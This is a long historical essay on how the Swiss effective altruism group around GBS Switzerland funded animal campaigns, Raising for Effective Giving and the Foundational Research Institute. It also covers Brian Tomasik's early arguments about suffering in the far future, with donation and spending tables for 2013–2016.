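Newborn babies can't reason or make agreements, yet hardly anyone thinks their pain matters less. This is a familiar objection to the secular case for putting humans first because we have those abilities. One could answer that babies belong to a species whose adults normally have them, but it is unclear why the abilities of others should determine how much a baby's pain matters, or a hen's. I think a more modest defence survives in part. Parents may favour their own children without believing that other children's pain is less bad, and perhaps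 humans may favour humans in the same way. That could justify helping people first, but it would be a poor justification for keeping hens in misery to make eggs slightly cheaper.

Few people deny that hens feel pain, since hens have nervous systems and react to injury much as we do, but there is serious doubt about how much they feel. The group could reply that even if a farm animal's suffering is on average only a thousandth as bad as that of a human in comparable distress, 60 billion animals a year would still be equivalent to 60 million people. This is a good reply when there is solid evidence that the animals feel something. It is more questionable when the numbers are enormous and the evidence is thin, because then almost any probability of sentience, however small, can dominate the calculation. That problem gets worse with each step beyond farm animals.

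**Wild animals.** The group had recruited people with Singer's drowning child thought experiment, in which a passer-by has to help a child he did not push into the pond. This made it hard for the group to argue, as many people do, that we are responsible for what happens on farms because we run them, but not for what foxes do to rabbits. If the passer-by has to help even though he is not to blame, it is not obvious why being blameless should excuse us from helping wild animals.

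The practical objection is stronger. Ecosystems are complicated, and protecting rabbits from foxes may cause many rabbits to starve. Defenders can answer that this is a reason to do research before intervening, and that people already vaccinate wild animals against rabies without disaster. I think this answers the objection to caring about wild animals, but defenders who give this answer also concede that there may be little to do for most of them now.

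How bad things are in nature depends partly on how animals reproduce. If a frog lays 2,000 eggs in her life and the population stays the same size, about two of her offspring survive to replace their parents, and the rest die before reproducing. This is much worse if very young frogs can suffer, because short lives with painful deaths then vastly outnumber long ones. The assessment also depends on values, since only someone who gives happiness some weight can hope that the survivors' pleasures make up for part of this suffering.

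Critics say that a computer simulating pain would feel nothing, just as a computer simulating a storm makes nothing wet. Perhaps feeling depends on living cells. Those who think a computer could feel pain reply with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a woman's brain cells one at a time with tiny devices that send exactly the same signals. She goes on talking and wincing as before, and it is hard to believe that her pain disappears at some particular cell or fades without her noticing.

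At most, this makes it plausible that a very close copy of a brain could feel, and some people will instead accept that the woman's pain fades. The argument doesn't help much in deciding whether a program with a quite different structure feels anything. Antispeciesism can't settle that question because it only concerns how to treat beings that feel, so an animal campaigner can consistently believe that no machine ever will.

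The argument also doesn't establish what to do first. If programs could suffer, people might copy them in huge numbers, which is a reason to think about the problem early. But someone who accepts all four steps could still spend all their money on helping hens, because hens are suffering now and we have a fair idea of what would help them.

### Did the campaigns lead the group to digital minds?

Parts of this path are documented in the 2013 camp talk on wild-animal suffering and in Brian Tomasik's 2015 interview on the same subject. On the page with the interview, GBS Switzerland recommended further reading by the philosopher Oscar Horta and described Tomasik's work at FRI as research on how to steer new technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence", in ethically safer directions. Tomasik therefore worked on both wild-animal suffering and AI. Neither GBS Switzerland nor Morgan claimed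 that one subject had led to the other, and GBS did not extend its definition of sentience to machines.

The campaigns' influence on the group's thinking is an inference. The group founded FRI, its research institute, in July 2013, about half a year before Sentience Politics launched and well before the first initiative, so the initiatives can't explain that decision. The canteen episode of 2012 and the ideas behind it came early enough to have had an influence, and people who had already argued in public that species does not matter may have found it easier to take digital minds seriously.

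Another explanation, which fits the dates at least as well, is that the campaigns and the research both grew out of a concern for suffering in general. Tomasik had made his name with a collection called "Essays on Reducing Suffering". Someone who starts from that concern has reason to campaign for hens and to study future technology, and doesn't need the first to arrive at the second. The campaigns could still have helped the research indirectly, by attracting supporters who already agreed that nonhuman suffering counts.

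## Who founded the Foundational Research Institute, and who worked there?

Brian Tomasik, a 26-year-old software engineer at Microsoft, started FRI with at least two Swiss effective altruists in the summer of 2013. He had been publishing essays on suffering for seven years, and his co-founders had associations that could accept donations and employ people. Up to 2015, FRI was in practice a research project of those associations, with its own name and website but no separate accounts.

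### Tomasik's path to FRI

In *Interview with Brian Tomasik*, Wiblin (2012) asked Tomasik what had first made him care about doing good. Tomasik said his family cared about social issues but he took little interest in them until late 2000, when he heard the consumer advocate Ralph Nader speak at a local college about how much suffering there is in the world. In 2003 his English teacher had the class write a weekly journal entry, usually on a philosophical topic. Tomasik kept writing after the school year ended and sent the collection to a few friends in 2005.

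Tomasik tells the rest of the story on his website, Essays on Reducing Suffering. In June 2006 he wrote to David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to phase out suffering in all living things. Pearce replied, "how can I encourage you to get a website?" Pearce soon reserved a domain for Tomasik, who learned HTML and put his essays online.

Until then Tomasik had been, in his words, "a very ordinary utilitarian" in the manner of Peter Singer, and he thought that creating new happiness was a moral priority, even in beings that did not exist yet. He changed his mind during 2006, after thinking about how awful suffering can be, reading Pearce on the subject, and meeting a friend who believed that happiness could not outweigh extreme suffering. He came to think that happiness doesn't compare with the awfulness of experiences like torture. On this view, if the illness in the earlier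 example of the hundred people were as bad as torture, the rich outcome would be worse however happy the other ninety-nine were.

In 2008 he changed the site's title from "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism" to "Essays on Reducing Suffering". He no longer accepted conventional utilitarianism, and he had noticed that many people dislike the word but almost everyone favours reducing suffering. If he chose the phrase partly for its broad appeal, others in the Basel group may have done the same. Sentience Politics' goal of reducing as much suffering as possible is therefore slightly weaker evidence of a suffering-focused outlook than it first seems.

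In another essay from 2006, Tomasik argued that activists should consider making a lot of money to give to the causes they care about. The Effective Altruism Forum calls this the first explicit argument for "earning to give", which later became a standard recommendation in effective altruism. Tomasik claims only to have been one of the first in the movement to describe it. After a degree in computer science at Swarthmore College, he followed his own advice and worked at Microsoft from 2009 to 2013, improving the ranking of search results on Bing. He has given about $200,000 to charity since 2009. Much of his work at Bing involved machine learning, on which he had already published as a student, and few other people who wrote about animal suffering knew the technology as well.

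He also wrote a great deal about animals. His best-known essay, on the importance of wild-animal suffering, dates from 2009, and in late 2012 he still considered the subject the most important current issue because of its scale. That year he began to help Animal Charity Evaluators, advising it on its founding, website and first hires, and he served on its board until 2015. The Basel group later used the organisation's conclusions to justify its own focus on farm animals.

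### From a poll to a website

Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute* collects most of the dates from the founding:

- **11 July 2013:** Tomasik starts a poll on Facebook to choose a name for a new organisation that will research future suffering.
- **30 August 2013:** Someone registers FRI's domain.
- **October 2013:** Tomasik leaves Microsoft to focus on research.
- **21 April 2014:** The Internet Archive saves its first copy of FRI's website.

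FRI dates its founding to July 2013, but it seems to have had no name for at least the first third of that month, so the "founding" was probably a decision among a few people to start something. The founders had settled on a name by the end of August. The website may be older than its first archived copy, because the Archive often takes a while to find a new site. Holly Morgan mentioned FRI in her report on the 2013 Swiss camp, so visitors to the group knew about it early on.

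The domain records also hint that one of the Swiss registered FRI's domain. The registration took place at 9:17 a.m. universal time, which was 11:17 a.m. in Basel but 2:17 a.m. on the American west coast, where Microsoft has its headquarters. When Tomasik moved his own essays to a new domain a year later, that domain was registered at 12:43 p.m. west coast time. However, Tomasik may have been travelling or up late when FRI's domain was registered.

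Tomasik left Microsoft even though he had argued for earning to give and was good at it. By that argument, he should have stayed if his salary could fund more good research than he could do himself. But in 2013 there was hardly anyone to hire who worked on suffering in the far future, so money could not buy much of this research. Tomasik describes writing about important and neglected topics as something he seems to be comparatively good at. He also believes that good ideas spread by themselves and that others will act on them, so he felt less urgency about putting his proposals into practice. Someone with this view has more reason to set up a research institute than a campaign.

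### The other founders

Tomasik writes on his personal website that he "helped to start" FRI. CLR, as FRI is now called, names two co-founders on its team page, Jonas Vollmer and Lucius Caviola. Vollmer, who has degrees in medicine and economics, co-founded it in 2013 and later led it as co-executive director. CLR also credits him with a key part in building the effective altruism community in continental Europe. Caviola went on to become a moral psychologist.

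CLR wrote these profiles years later, and they cover only its staff, recent former staff and advisers. Someone who had helped in 2013 and then left would not appear. EAF's co-founder Adriano Mannino may well have been involved, but CLR does not list him.

None of the three founders' profiles explains how Tomasik, an American essayist, came to work with an association in Basel. They could have met in several ways. By November 2012 Tomasik was a member of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers, which was also the subject of Caviola's talk in St. Gallen that year. Tomasik wrote regularly on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, and the Swiss shared his unusual interest in wild animals. He had also studied German for seven years, which may have helped. Perhaps the Swiss read his essays and wrote to him, as he had once written to Pearce.

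Working with the Basel group let Tomasik avoid most of the work of setting up a separate body, which would have needed a committee, a bank account and an application for tax exemption. The Swiss gained a researcher with a body of work and a small readership. His site had about 145 unique page views a day in 2013.

Tomasik began to focus on suffering in 2006, five years before the name "effective altruism" existed and before there is any record of the Swiss circle, so he cannot have got his ethics from the Basel group. The Swiss may have got some of their ethics from him, or they may have reached similar views separately and chosen him as a partner for that reason.

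### In collaboration, or in house?

The Effective Altruism Foundation describes FRI's place in the group differently for 2014 and 2015. For 2014, it writes that GBS Switzerland conducts research "in collaboration with" FRI, wording that would suit an outside partner. The 2014 accounts have a heading for research but none for FRI. The 2015 accounts have no research heading and list FRI separately, alongside REG and Sentience Politics, with expenses of CHF 72,261.

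FRI was described as independent in 2014 and as part of the Swiss group a year later, but this was more likely a change of label than a takeover. Morgan had already counted FRI among the things the Swiss established in 2013, and GBS Switzerland was calling Tomasik "our researcher" by February 2015.

The group's research blog, Crucial Considerations, is further evidence of this. A crucial consideration is a fact or argument that would change our view of which actions are best. One example is whether eating less beef increases or reduces the suffering of wild animals, since the answer could overturn the case for some meat-free campaigns. The foundation describes the blog as a project of GBS Switzerland, separate from FRI. Timelines lists it as one of FRI's blogs and dates its domain registration to 30 November 2014. Apparently, people paid little attention to which of the two organisations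 it belonged to.

Still, "collaboration" described the position of Tomasik, FRI's best-known researcher, fairly well. He doesn't list GBS Switzerland or EACH as an employer on his résumé. In 2015 he briefly worked for FlyHomes, a property start-up, where he built a model to predict house prices in Seattle. He was therefore probably living some 8,000 kilometres from the office in Basel for at least part of that year.

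GBS Switzerland paid most of FRI's expenses in 2015, and EACH paid the rest. The new foundation paid none, although later descriptions call it FRI's parent organisation. The two associations' committees were therefore legally responsible for FRI's money and contracts, regardless of its researchers' titles.

After the change to a foundation, Tomasik treated FRI as one of EAF's activities. His *My Donation Recommendations* scores charities by how much suffering he expects them to prevent. It lists FRI separately from EAF's "activities besides FRI", giving them 200 and 170 points respectively, and gives the Against Malaria Foundation 2. The page dates from November 2014, but *Brian Tomasik on charity* (Grilo, 2024) gives May 2018 as its last substantial update, so the scores may be later than the founding period.

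The unit is arbitrary, and a co-founder is hardly a neutral judge of his own institute. But his margin for FRI is plus or minus 400, which gives a range of −200 to 600. He thought there was a real chance that FRI's work would increase suffering, and he recommended it anyway because he expected the possible benefits to outweigh the possible harm.

### Who did the research

GBS Switzerland called Tomasik FRI's director, while he gives his title as researcher. He did both jobs. By his own account, he wrote essays and scholarly articles for FRI, raised its entire budget for 2015 and hired its first full-time employee. He also says on the donations page that he volunteers for FRI, a remark that could date from any time between 2014 and 2018. But because the first full-time employee was someone else, Tomasik can't have worked there full-time as an employee before that hire.

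He does not name the person he hired. He probably hired them in 2014 or 2015, since he mentions the hiring together with the 2015 budget. He presumably chose the person and found the money for the salary, while GBS Switzerland or EACH signed the contract.

The likeliest candidates co-wrote *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a German discussion paper on the opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence. The paper lists David Althaus, Lukas Gloor and Jonathan Erhardt as research associates of EAF and Mannino as its co-president. The two outside co-authors were the physicist Adrian Hutter of the University of Basel and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz.

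EAF took over the group's activities only in November 2015, so the paper probably dates from the end of that year or later. Its authors' job titles are therefore weak evidence of what they were doing a year earlier. The paper also doesn't explicitly link any of them to FRI. FRI did not employ people itself, which may explain the omission, or the authors may have divided their time between FRI and the group's other projects. Althaus and Gloor had certainly written for FRI by September 2016, when it published their paper on reducing risks of astronomical suffering. Althaus is now president of the foundation's board.

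| Person | Role by about the end of 2015 | Employer | Earlier work for animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Tomasik | Researcher and director of FRI | Apparently none for his FRI work | Essays on wild animals; helped to set up Animal Charity Evaluators |
| David Althaus | Research associate | EAF | Not documented |
| Lukas Gloor | Research associate | EAF | Not documented |
| Jonathan Erhardt | Research associate | EAF | Not documented |

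This list omits two researchers whom readers may associate with FRI. Caspar Oesterheld worked there from 2016 to 2018. Kaj Sotala won a grant for AI safety research from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and Timelines adds that he "is at FRI". But Issa Rice, who compiled the timeline, was checking its sources in 2018, so the remark may describe Sotala's job in 2018 rather than 2015.

The staff was very small, and only Tomasik has a documented history of working for animals. The others belonged to a group that campaigned for animals, and some may have helped with the canteen proposals, though this is a guess. Tomasik was on the board of Animal Charity Evaluators when he started FRI, and he stayed on it until 2015 while studying how to make artificial intelligence ethically safer.

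## Where did the money come from, and who decided how it was spent?

Nearly all of the money came from individuals, who decided where most of it went. The group passed more than 60% of its funds on to other charities, which donors could choose. That left about CHF 300,000 for its own projects in 2014 and CHF 391,000 in 2015. Among those projects, research received the least money in both years, but its funding grew the fastest.

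### Individual donors and their taxes

In 2013 individuals gave 93% of the group's income, and membership fees made up the other 7%. The Effective Altruism Foundation still lists people who pledge a percentage of their income first among its major sources of funding.

Large donors had a good reason to prefer EACH as long as it was the only one of the two associations with tax-deductible status. If a donor pays 30% tax on the top part of her income, a deductible gift of CHF 10,000 costs her only CHF 7,000. EACH used the donations to hire some of the staff.

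In 2014, EACH paid 41% of the cost of movement building and operations but only 1% of the cost of research, or CHF 308. This split probably depended on which association had employed whom, rather than on any dislike of research among EACH's members. In 2015, EACH paid only 14% of the group's own spending and made no grants, presumably because donors no longer gained anything by choosing it.

Tax also explains why so much money passed through Basel on its way to charities abroad. A Swiss donor can't normally deduct a gift made directly to a malaria charity in London, but she can deduct a gift to a Swiss charity that forwards it. Effective Altruism Foundation's *2021 ANBI standard form EAF CH* describes this as a regular service in which the foundation collects donations, pays them out as grants and makes sure that the recipients use them as intended. The associations already offered something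 similar in 2014, when donors could name the international charities they wanted to support and the board was able to fulfil "all of these wishes".

The word "wishes" suggests that the board formally made the final decision. In practice the donors decided, so the largest item in the accounts is poor evidence of what the group itself thought most important.

### How Raising for Effective Giving worked

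Adriano Mannino, a co-founder of the foundation, had trouble persuading the public that some charities are much better than others. Goldstein (2014) reports in *Poker Players Use Science To Effectively Give To Charities* that some newspapers had objected to ranking charities and thought all altruism deserved the same praise. Mannino went looking for people who had money and were comfortable with rankings.

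Liv Boeree, a professional poker player who had won $1.6 million in one tournament, was asking herself and her fellow players what they were contributing to the world. Mutual friends put her in touch with Mannino, and she travelled to Switzerland to have dinner with him. "They completely sold me," she told Goldstein. They launched REG with a few others in July 2014 at the World Series of Poker in Las Vegas.

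The EA Forum lists four poker players as the founders of REG: Boeree, Igor Kurganov, Philipp Gruissem and Stefan Huber. The Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung says its Swiss chapter founded REG together with professional players. Both accounts could be true if the players provided the names and contacts while the chapter provided the idea, the staff and the bank account. The chapter certainly paid most of REG's costs.

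Members promised to give at least 2% of their winnings to charities on REG's list. Many wore REG patches at televised tournaments. About 50 professionals had joined by the second half of 2014, and many of the players involved were German. Daniel Negreanu, one of the best-known players in the world, wrote on Twitter that he "couldn't be more impressed" with "The Germans".

The group thought that poker players would take to effective altruism because they already reason in terms of expected value, meaning the average result of a decision if it were repeated many times. If a player has to put in $100 for a 30% chance of winning the $400 on the table, she gains 0.3 × 400 − 0.7 × 100 = $50 on average, so she should play, although she will lose seven times out of ten. Similarly, a charity with a 10% chance of curing 5,000 people cures 500 on average, which is more than a charity that will certainly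 cure 100. A poker player is less likely than most people to be put off by the 90% chance that the first charity will cure no one. Most of the charities that REG promoted at first were much less risky than this. They treated children for worms or gave out bed nets, and REG judged them partly by how much money they needed to save one life.

Poker winnings are an unreliable source of income for a charity. Boeree admitted at the end of 2014 that since the launch she had won nothing she could give away. But that November Martin Jacobson, wearing the patch on his sleeve, won $10 million in the main event of the World Series of Poker. He gave $250,000 through REG, slightly more than his pledge required.

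### Money for other charities and money for the group

The sums REG raised were mostly not income for the group. In an essay about where to donate, Dickens (2015) collected the figures from REG's quarterly reports. In thousands of dollars, they come to:

| Quarter | Total raised | For GBS Switzerland | For other charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2014 | 38 | 18 | 20 |
| October–December 2014 | 369 | 126 | 243 |
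| January–March 2015 | 57 | 4 | 53 |
| April–June 2015 | 153 | 30 | 123 |
| Total | 617 | 178 | 439 |

About 60% of the money came in a single quarter, though Dickens found it reassuring that it came from several people over several quarters. If Jacobson gave his $250,000 all at once, it must have been in that quarter, because REG raised less than that in each of the others. His gift would then be about 40% of what REG raised in its first year.

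Animal Charity Evaluators and groups that promote vegetarianism received $125,000 of the money for other charities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on the safety of advanced AI, received $53,000, all of it in the spring of 2015. Most of the rest went to charities that GiveWell recommended. Some of these gifts may have passed through the Basel accounts as grants. Even if all the 2014 gifts did, they would make up only about half of that year's grants, so the group's other donors must have supplied the rest.

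The $178,000 for GBS Switzerland mattered more to the group's own work. In 2014 the group received $144,000 this way, about CHF 132,000 at that year's exchange rate. This equals 44% of what it spent on its own projects that year, though some of the money may have arrived too late to spend by the end of December. REG cost CHF 47,812, which left about CHF 84,000 for everything else, nearly three times the year's spending on research. Poker players were therefore probably among the most important backers of the group's own projects, including those unrelated to poker or poverty.

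Later descriptions of REG can obscure this distinction. The Effective Altruism Foundation writes that the project has advised over 500 donors and raised more than $14 million since 2014. Caviola gives the same total but attributes all of it to poker players. Most of the money was for other charities, so the group in Basel did not have $14 million to spend.

### Why outsiders gave to REG

Dickens decided in September 2015 to give his whole donation budget for the year to REG. He considered MIRI the best charity if AI safety was the most important cause, and Animal Charity Evaluators the best if animal welfare was. He was unsure which cause was more important, so he worked out how valuable REG was on each assumption.

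On the first assumption, he counted a dollar raised for MIRI at full value, a dollar for GBS Switzerland as 20 cents, and a dollar for the mostly GiveWell-recommended charities as 10 cents, with other weights in between. He put REG's costs up to mid-2015 at $100,000. By this count, REG had raised the equivalent of about $156,000 for MIRI, or $16 for every $10 it spent. On the second assumption, which used different weights, it had raised $15 for every $10. REG looked like a good investment either way, so he preferred it to choosing between the two causes.

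His result depended heavily on one quarter's actual gifts to MIRI, which made up $53,000 of the $156,000. Without them, REG would have barely covered its costs on the first assumption. He thought more such gifts were likely, because REG's director, Ruairi Donnelly, had told him that REG was meeting more donors interested in the far future.

A blogger made a similar choice that year for a simpler reason. In *2015 donations* (Aceso Under Glass, 2015), she reported giving $5,000 to REG. She was generally sceptical of charities that raise money for other charities, but she liked that REG had begun with a very specific mission.

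These were restricted donations, which donors give for a named project. The board may use unrestricted donations as it judges best. REG had no separate account for donations, so Dickens advised his readers to give to GBS Switzerland and earmark the money for REG. He didn't recommend FRI. He enjoyed its essays but couldn't tell how much good they did, and he wrote that he would more seriously consider giving if FRI were more open about how it used its funds. FRI was at a disadvantage because research on suffering in the far future has no measure comparable to the amount of money a fundraiser raises.

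### What the group spent, 2014 and 2015

The Effective Altruism Foundation has published spending by project for both years. In this table, the percentages leave out the grants:

| Project | 2014 (CHF) | Share of own spending | 2015 (CHF) | Share of own spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REG | 47,812 | 16% | 75,166 | 19% |
| Sentience Politics | 112,524 | 37% | 112,431 | 29% |
| "Research" in 2014, "FRI" in 2015 | 29,204 | 10% | 72,261 | 18% |
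| "Movement Building & Operations" in 2014, "Outreach" in 2015 | 110,894 | 37% | 131,413 | 34% |
| **Own spending** | **300,434** | **100%** | **391,271** | **100%** |
| Grants | 494,935 | – | 728,067 | – |
| **Total** | **795,369** | – | **1,119,338** | – |

Grants made up 62% of total spending in 2014 and 65% in 2015. They should be excluded when judging the group's priorities, because a large donation for bed nets would otherwise make research look less important to the group. Research rose from 3.7% to 6.5% of total spending, and from about 10% to 18% of the group's own spending, which excludes grants.

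Over the same period, Sentience Politics' share of the group's own spending fell from 37% to 29%. The group spent the same amount on these animal campaigns in both years, to within a hundred francs, while its total spending grew by about CHF 91,000. Nearly half of that increase went to research, and the rest went to REG and outreach.

The change seems to have begun before 2014, though the earlier figures are rougher. In 2013 about 70% of expenses were grants and about 25% went to Sentience Politics. The remaining 5% or so covered everything else, including any research in FRI's first half-year. Campaigning for animals therefore made up about five-sixths of the group's own spending in 2013, but two years later animals received less than a third of it.

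The 2014 and 2015 figures may not be fully comparable, because the 2014 heading "Research" and the 2015 heading "FRI" may not cover the same work. "Research" presumably included the blog Crucial Considerations, though the blog started too late in 2014 to have cost much. In 2015 the group may have counted the blog under FRI or under outreach. If it was under outreach, the table understates the growth of research. The foundation also describes the 2014 figures as donations allocated to projects, but the 2015 figures as expenses.

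Relabelling is unlikely to explain the whole increase. For research to have stayed at 10% of the group's own spending, nearly half of the FRI money (about CHF 34,000) would have had to go to things that came under other headings the year before.

Spending is also a poor measure of how much research people did. Brian Tomasik apparently drew no salary from the associations, so his essays cost them almost nothing. When FRI hired its first full-time employee, spending rose much more than the amount of research did. In 2015 FRI cost roughly one average Swiss salary.

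### Who paid for FRI in 2015?

Tomasik claimed to have raised FRI's entire budget for 2015, but his claim doesn't include the size of that budget, and actual spending may have differed from it. The group spent CHF 72,261 on FRI, of which GBS Switzerland paid CHF 64,039 and EACH paid CHF 8,222. These payments are consistent with his claim, because money that he raised for FRI had to go through one of the associations.

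If he means that he found donors who gave specifically for FRI, the growth of research in 2015 was funded by new money that the animal campaigns would not otherwise have had. The constant spending on Sentience Politics fits this well. The associations' committees would then only have had to accept the gifts, without choosing research over animal campaigns.

But "fundraised" could mean several things. Tomasik may have persuaded the committees to set aside some of their unrestricted money, or he may have donated part of the budget himself. In 2016 donors earmarked only CHF 52,394 for FRI, less than FRI had cost in 2015. Either his donors stopped earmarking their gifts once the new foundation took over, or some of the 2015 budget had not come from gifts earmarked for FRI.

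### Donors and the board in 2016

The year 2016 lies just outside the founding period, but for that year the Effective Altruism Foundation has published restricted and unrestricted donations separately. This makes it possible to compare what donors chose with what the board chose. The figures cover the four projects only, without the money for outside charities:

| Project | Restricted by donors (CHF) | Allocated by the board (CHF) | Board's part of the project's donations |
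|---|---|---|---|
| REG | 134,621 (36%) | 69,073 (8%) | 34% |
| Sentience Politics | 134,687 (36%) | 90,630 (10%) | 40% |
| Outreach | 50,672 (14%) | 279,592 (32%) | 85% |
| FRI | 52,394 (14%) | 438,622 (50%) | 89% |
| **Total** | **372,375** | **877,918** | **70%** |

Donors who named a project gave 14% of their money to FRI and 36% to Sentience Politics, while the board gave FRI 50% of the money it was free to allocate and Sentience Politics 10%. If the board had divided its money in the same proportions as those donors, FRI would have received about CHF 176,000 in donations that year instead of CHF 491,000. The board's decisions mattered far more to FRI than to REG or Sentience Politics, which both got most of their donations from donors who named them.

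The foundation says that it considered the "interest and preferences of the donors", as well as how effective it thought each project was and how much more money each could use. Donors who didn't name a project gave more than twice as much as those who did. They may have told the board that they cared about research, or they may have known what the board thought and given for that reason. It is therefore probably too simple to say that the leadership wanted research and the donors wanted animal campaigns and poker.

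Donors who earmark their gifts are also an unusual group. REG and Sentience Politics had their own public profiles, and someone who came across REG at a poker table might never have heard of FRI. Donors who knew FRI had less reason to restrict their gifts. Tomasik later rated the foundation's other activities almost as highly as FRI, and a donor who agreed with him would have lost little by letting the board decide.

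The board could also offset restricted gifts with unrestricted money. For example, a board with CHF 400,000 in unrestricted donations might plan to give CHF 200,000 to each of two projects. If donors instead earmarked CHF 130,000 of that sum for the first project, the board could add CHF 70,000 to it and still give CHF 200,000 to the second, so the earmarking would change nothing. Dickens similarly suspected that his gift to a charity might only replace money that a larger funder would have given.

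If the board reasoned this way in 2016, the 50% exaggerates its preference for FRI, because the board was partly compensating for restricted gifts to the other projects. In that case, the split of all donations is a better measure. FRI received 39%, outreach 26%, Sentience Politics 18% and REG 16%. FRI's share of all donations was still much larger than its share of restricted gifts.

Much of this money didn't pay for research in 2016. FRI had about CHF 567,000 available that year, including about CHF 76,000 of other income. It recorded a surplus of 315,703, presumably in francs, so it spent only about CHF 251,000. FRI could have covered this spending even if the board had followed the proportions of the restricted gifts exactly. The money the board added beyond those proportions was in effect a reserve for research in later years.

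## What did the institute's early research argue?

The best-documented part of FRI's research through 2015 is a set of essays by Brian Tomasik. He argued that settling space would probably increase suffering, that people who fear this should bargain with those who want to settle space, and that countries should avoid racing to build artificial intelligence. He also argued that some existing computer programs already matter morally, though only a tiny bit.

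Tomasik keeps revising his work, so the versions now online can mislead about what he thought at the time. He explains the dates on his personal website in *About this site* (Tomasik, 2018): a "last nontrivial update" only means that he changed something, perhaps a single paragraph, and not that he reread the rest. In Essays on Reducing Suffering he adds that he doesn't necessarily agree with everything he wrote a few years ago, or even a few months ago. His four main texts from the period have these dates:

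- Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011): first written in December 2011, with major updates until October 2013 and the latest change in July 2019.
- Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013): first written on 26 July 2013, latest change in February 2018.
- Tomasik's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013): first written on 5 December 2013, latest change in February 2016.
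- Tomasik's *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014): written in March and April 2014, final version of 29 October 2014.

Only the last of these is certain to be unchanged since 2015. The others contain some obvious later additions. The essay on astronomical suffering credits Caspar Oesterheld, who joined FRI in 2016, with a point about competition from aliens, and the arms-race essay cites a book from 2014. The arms-race essay also cites a 2016 article on how races encourage risk-taking, but that passage may predate the article, because the link beside the citation leads to a November 2013 announcement of the same work.

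### Would settling space increase suffering?

By March 2013, Tomasik was estimating a chance of about 70% that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevents. The estimate covers suffering but not happiness, so a classical utilitarian could accept it and still favour colonisation.

His main reason was that life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of the energy its star gives off. A civilisation that captured much more could run far more computation than biology ever has, and total suffering would grow unless very little of that computation involved it. He had three main possibilities in mind. Settlers might bring wild animals to other planets. Scientists might simulate evolution in such detail that the simulated animals feel pain, and most of them would die soon after birth, as in nature. Advanced AI might rely on what he called suffering subroutines, parts of a larger program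 that learn through something like pain and that people keep running because they are useful.

Colonisation could also reduce suffering. David Pearce, who had encouraged Tomasik to start his website, imagined "cosmic rescue missions" to help animals on other planets. Tomasik liked the idea but thought colonisation was more likely to spread animal suffering than to relieve it. We know that animals from Earth can suffer, but nobody has found animals on other planets. There may also be many more planets where people could introduce life than planets that already have it.

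Aliens complicate the estimate in another way, because a crueller civilisation might take the space that humans leave empty. In a rough calculation, Tomasik gave colonisation by aliens a value of −1 and colonisation guided by human values a value of −0.5. If humans lost control of the process, to a rogue AI for example, the value would also be −1. With a 50% chance of losing control, colonisation from Earth has an expected value of 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.75. Staying at home has an expected value of −1 times the probability that aliens come instead, so going is better only if that probability is above 75%. Tomasik found a probability that high hard to believe.

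The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. If the chance of losing control were only 10%, the threshold would fall to 55%. Tomasik cited this problem as a main reason he remained uncertain whether colonisation from Earth would be good or bad. A 70% estimate based on such guesses could easily have been 50% or 90%.

Tomasik preferred that people who care most about suffering offer to accept space colonisation if others take precautions against suffering there, rather than try to stop it. He thought an attempt to stop it would almost certainly fail, since whoever keeps developing the technology will end up with most of the power, and might also turn "suffering reducers" into a term of abuse. He already held this position during the founding period. In the abstract of the version of *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that FRI dated to April 2015 (Tomasik, 2015), he recommends making an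 intergalactic future good if it happens, rather than making sure that it happens.

### A sure thing or a long shot?

A group with a limited budget still has to decide whether to work on the far future at all. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose it can pay for one of two projects:

- An animal campaign is certain to avert 1,000 units of suffering.
- A research project has a one-in-a-million chance of affecting 10¹² units of suffering in the far future.

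If the research can only help, its expected value is 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁶ units, a thousand times that of the campaign. But research can backfire. Suppose that, if it has any effect, it has a 0.5005 probability of preventing those 10¹² units and a 0.4995 probability of causing as many. Its expected value is then (0.5005 − 0.4995) × 10⁶ = 1,000 units, the same as the campaign's.

Nearly all of the advantage depends on knowing whether the effect is good or bad, which indirectly favours research. If a year of study raised the probability of helping from 0.5005 to 0.51, the same long shot would be worth 20,000 units instead of 1,000. A group that believes the stakes are this high should therefore spend money on finding out what helps before it spends much on putting that into practice.

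Tomasik also responded to uncertainty by looking for projects that would be good in many futures. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of publications, *Future Suffering & Macrostrategy*, the summary of an essay on the cost-effectiveness of charities recommends moral reflection, effective altruism itself and institutions that benefit all sides. This advice is sensible, but it was also convenient for a group already building an effective altruism movement.

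The reasoning about long shots has serious weaknesses. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance of changing the far future, and if the true figure is one in a billion, the research is worth only 1,000 units even if it's certain to help. People can also justify almost any project by assuming larger stakes. A poker player can trust expected value because her luck roughly evens out over thousands of hands, but there is only one far future, and a group that bets on one-in-a-million chances will almost certainly achieve nothing. Some people think it should bet anyway because expected value is what matters. Others think the near-certainty of failure is a good reason to doubt that expected value is the right guide in such cases.

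The other weakness is that the probability of 0.5005 is as much a guess as the other numbers. If the two probabilities were swapped, the research would be worth −1,000 units, and it is hard to see what evidence could show in advance which case is right. Even research could make things worse, for instance by drawing attention to dangerous technologies. Tomasik's later score for FRI included a large chance of a negative result, which shows that he took this problem seriously.

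One can also argue for short-term work while accepting all the large numbers. Advanced civilisations may run many simulations of their ancestors, in which case most copies of us live in simulations that end fairly soon. Helping others now then has the same effect in every copy, while work on the far future helps only where there is a far future. Suppose there are 1,000 copies of the group in the illustration, and 999 are in short-lived simulations. If they all choose the campaign, they avert 1,000 × 1,000 = 10⁶ units of suffering. If they all choose research that can only help, just the one copy outside the simulations can succeed, so the expected value is again 10⁶ and research loses its thousandfold advantage.

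The Center on Long-Term Risk lists an essay with this argument but gives no date, so the essay may have been written after 2015. The argument holds only if the simulated animals can suffer too, and it replaces one unmeasurable number with another. But it shows that taking speculative arguments seriously doesn't always favour the far future.

### Gains from compromise

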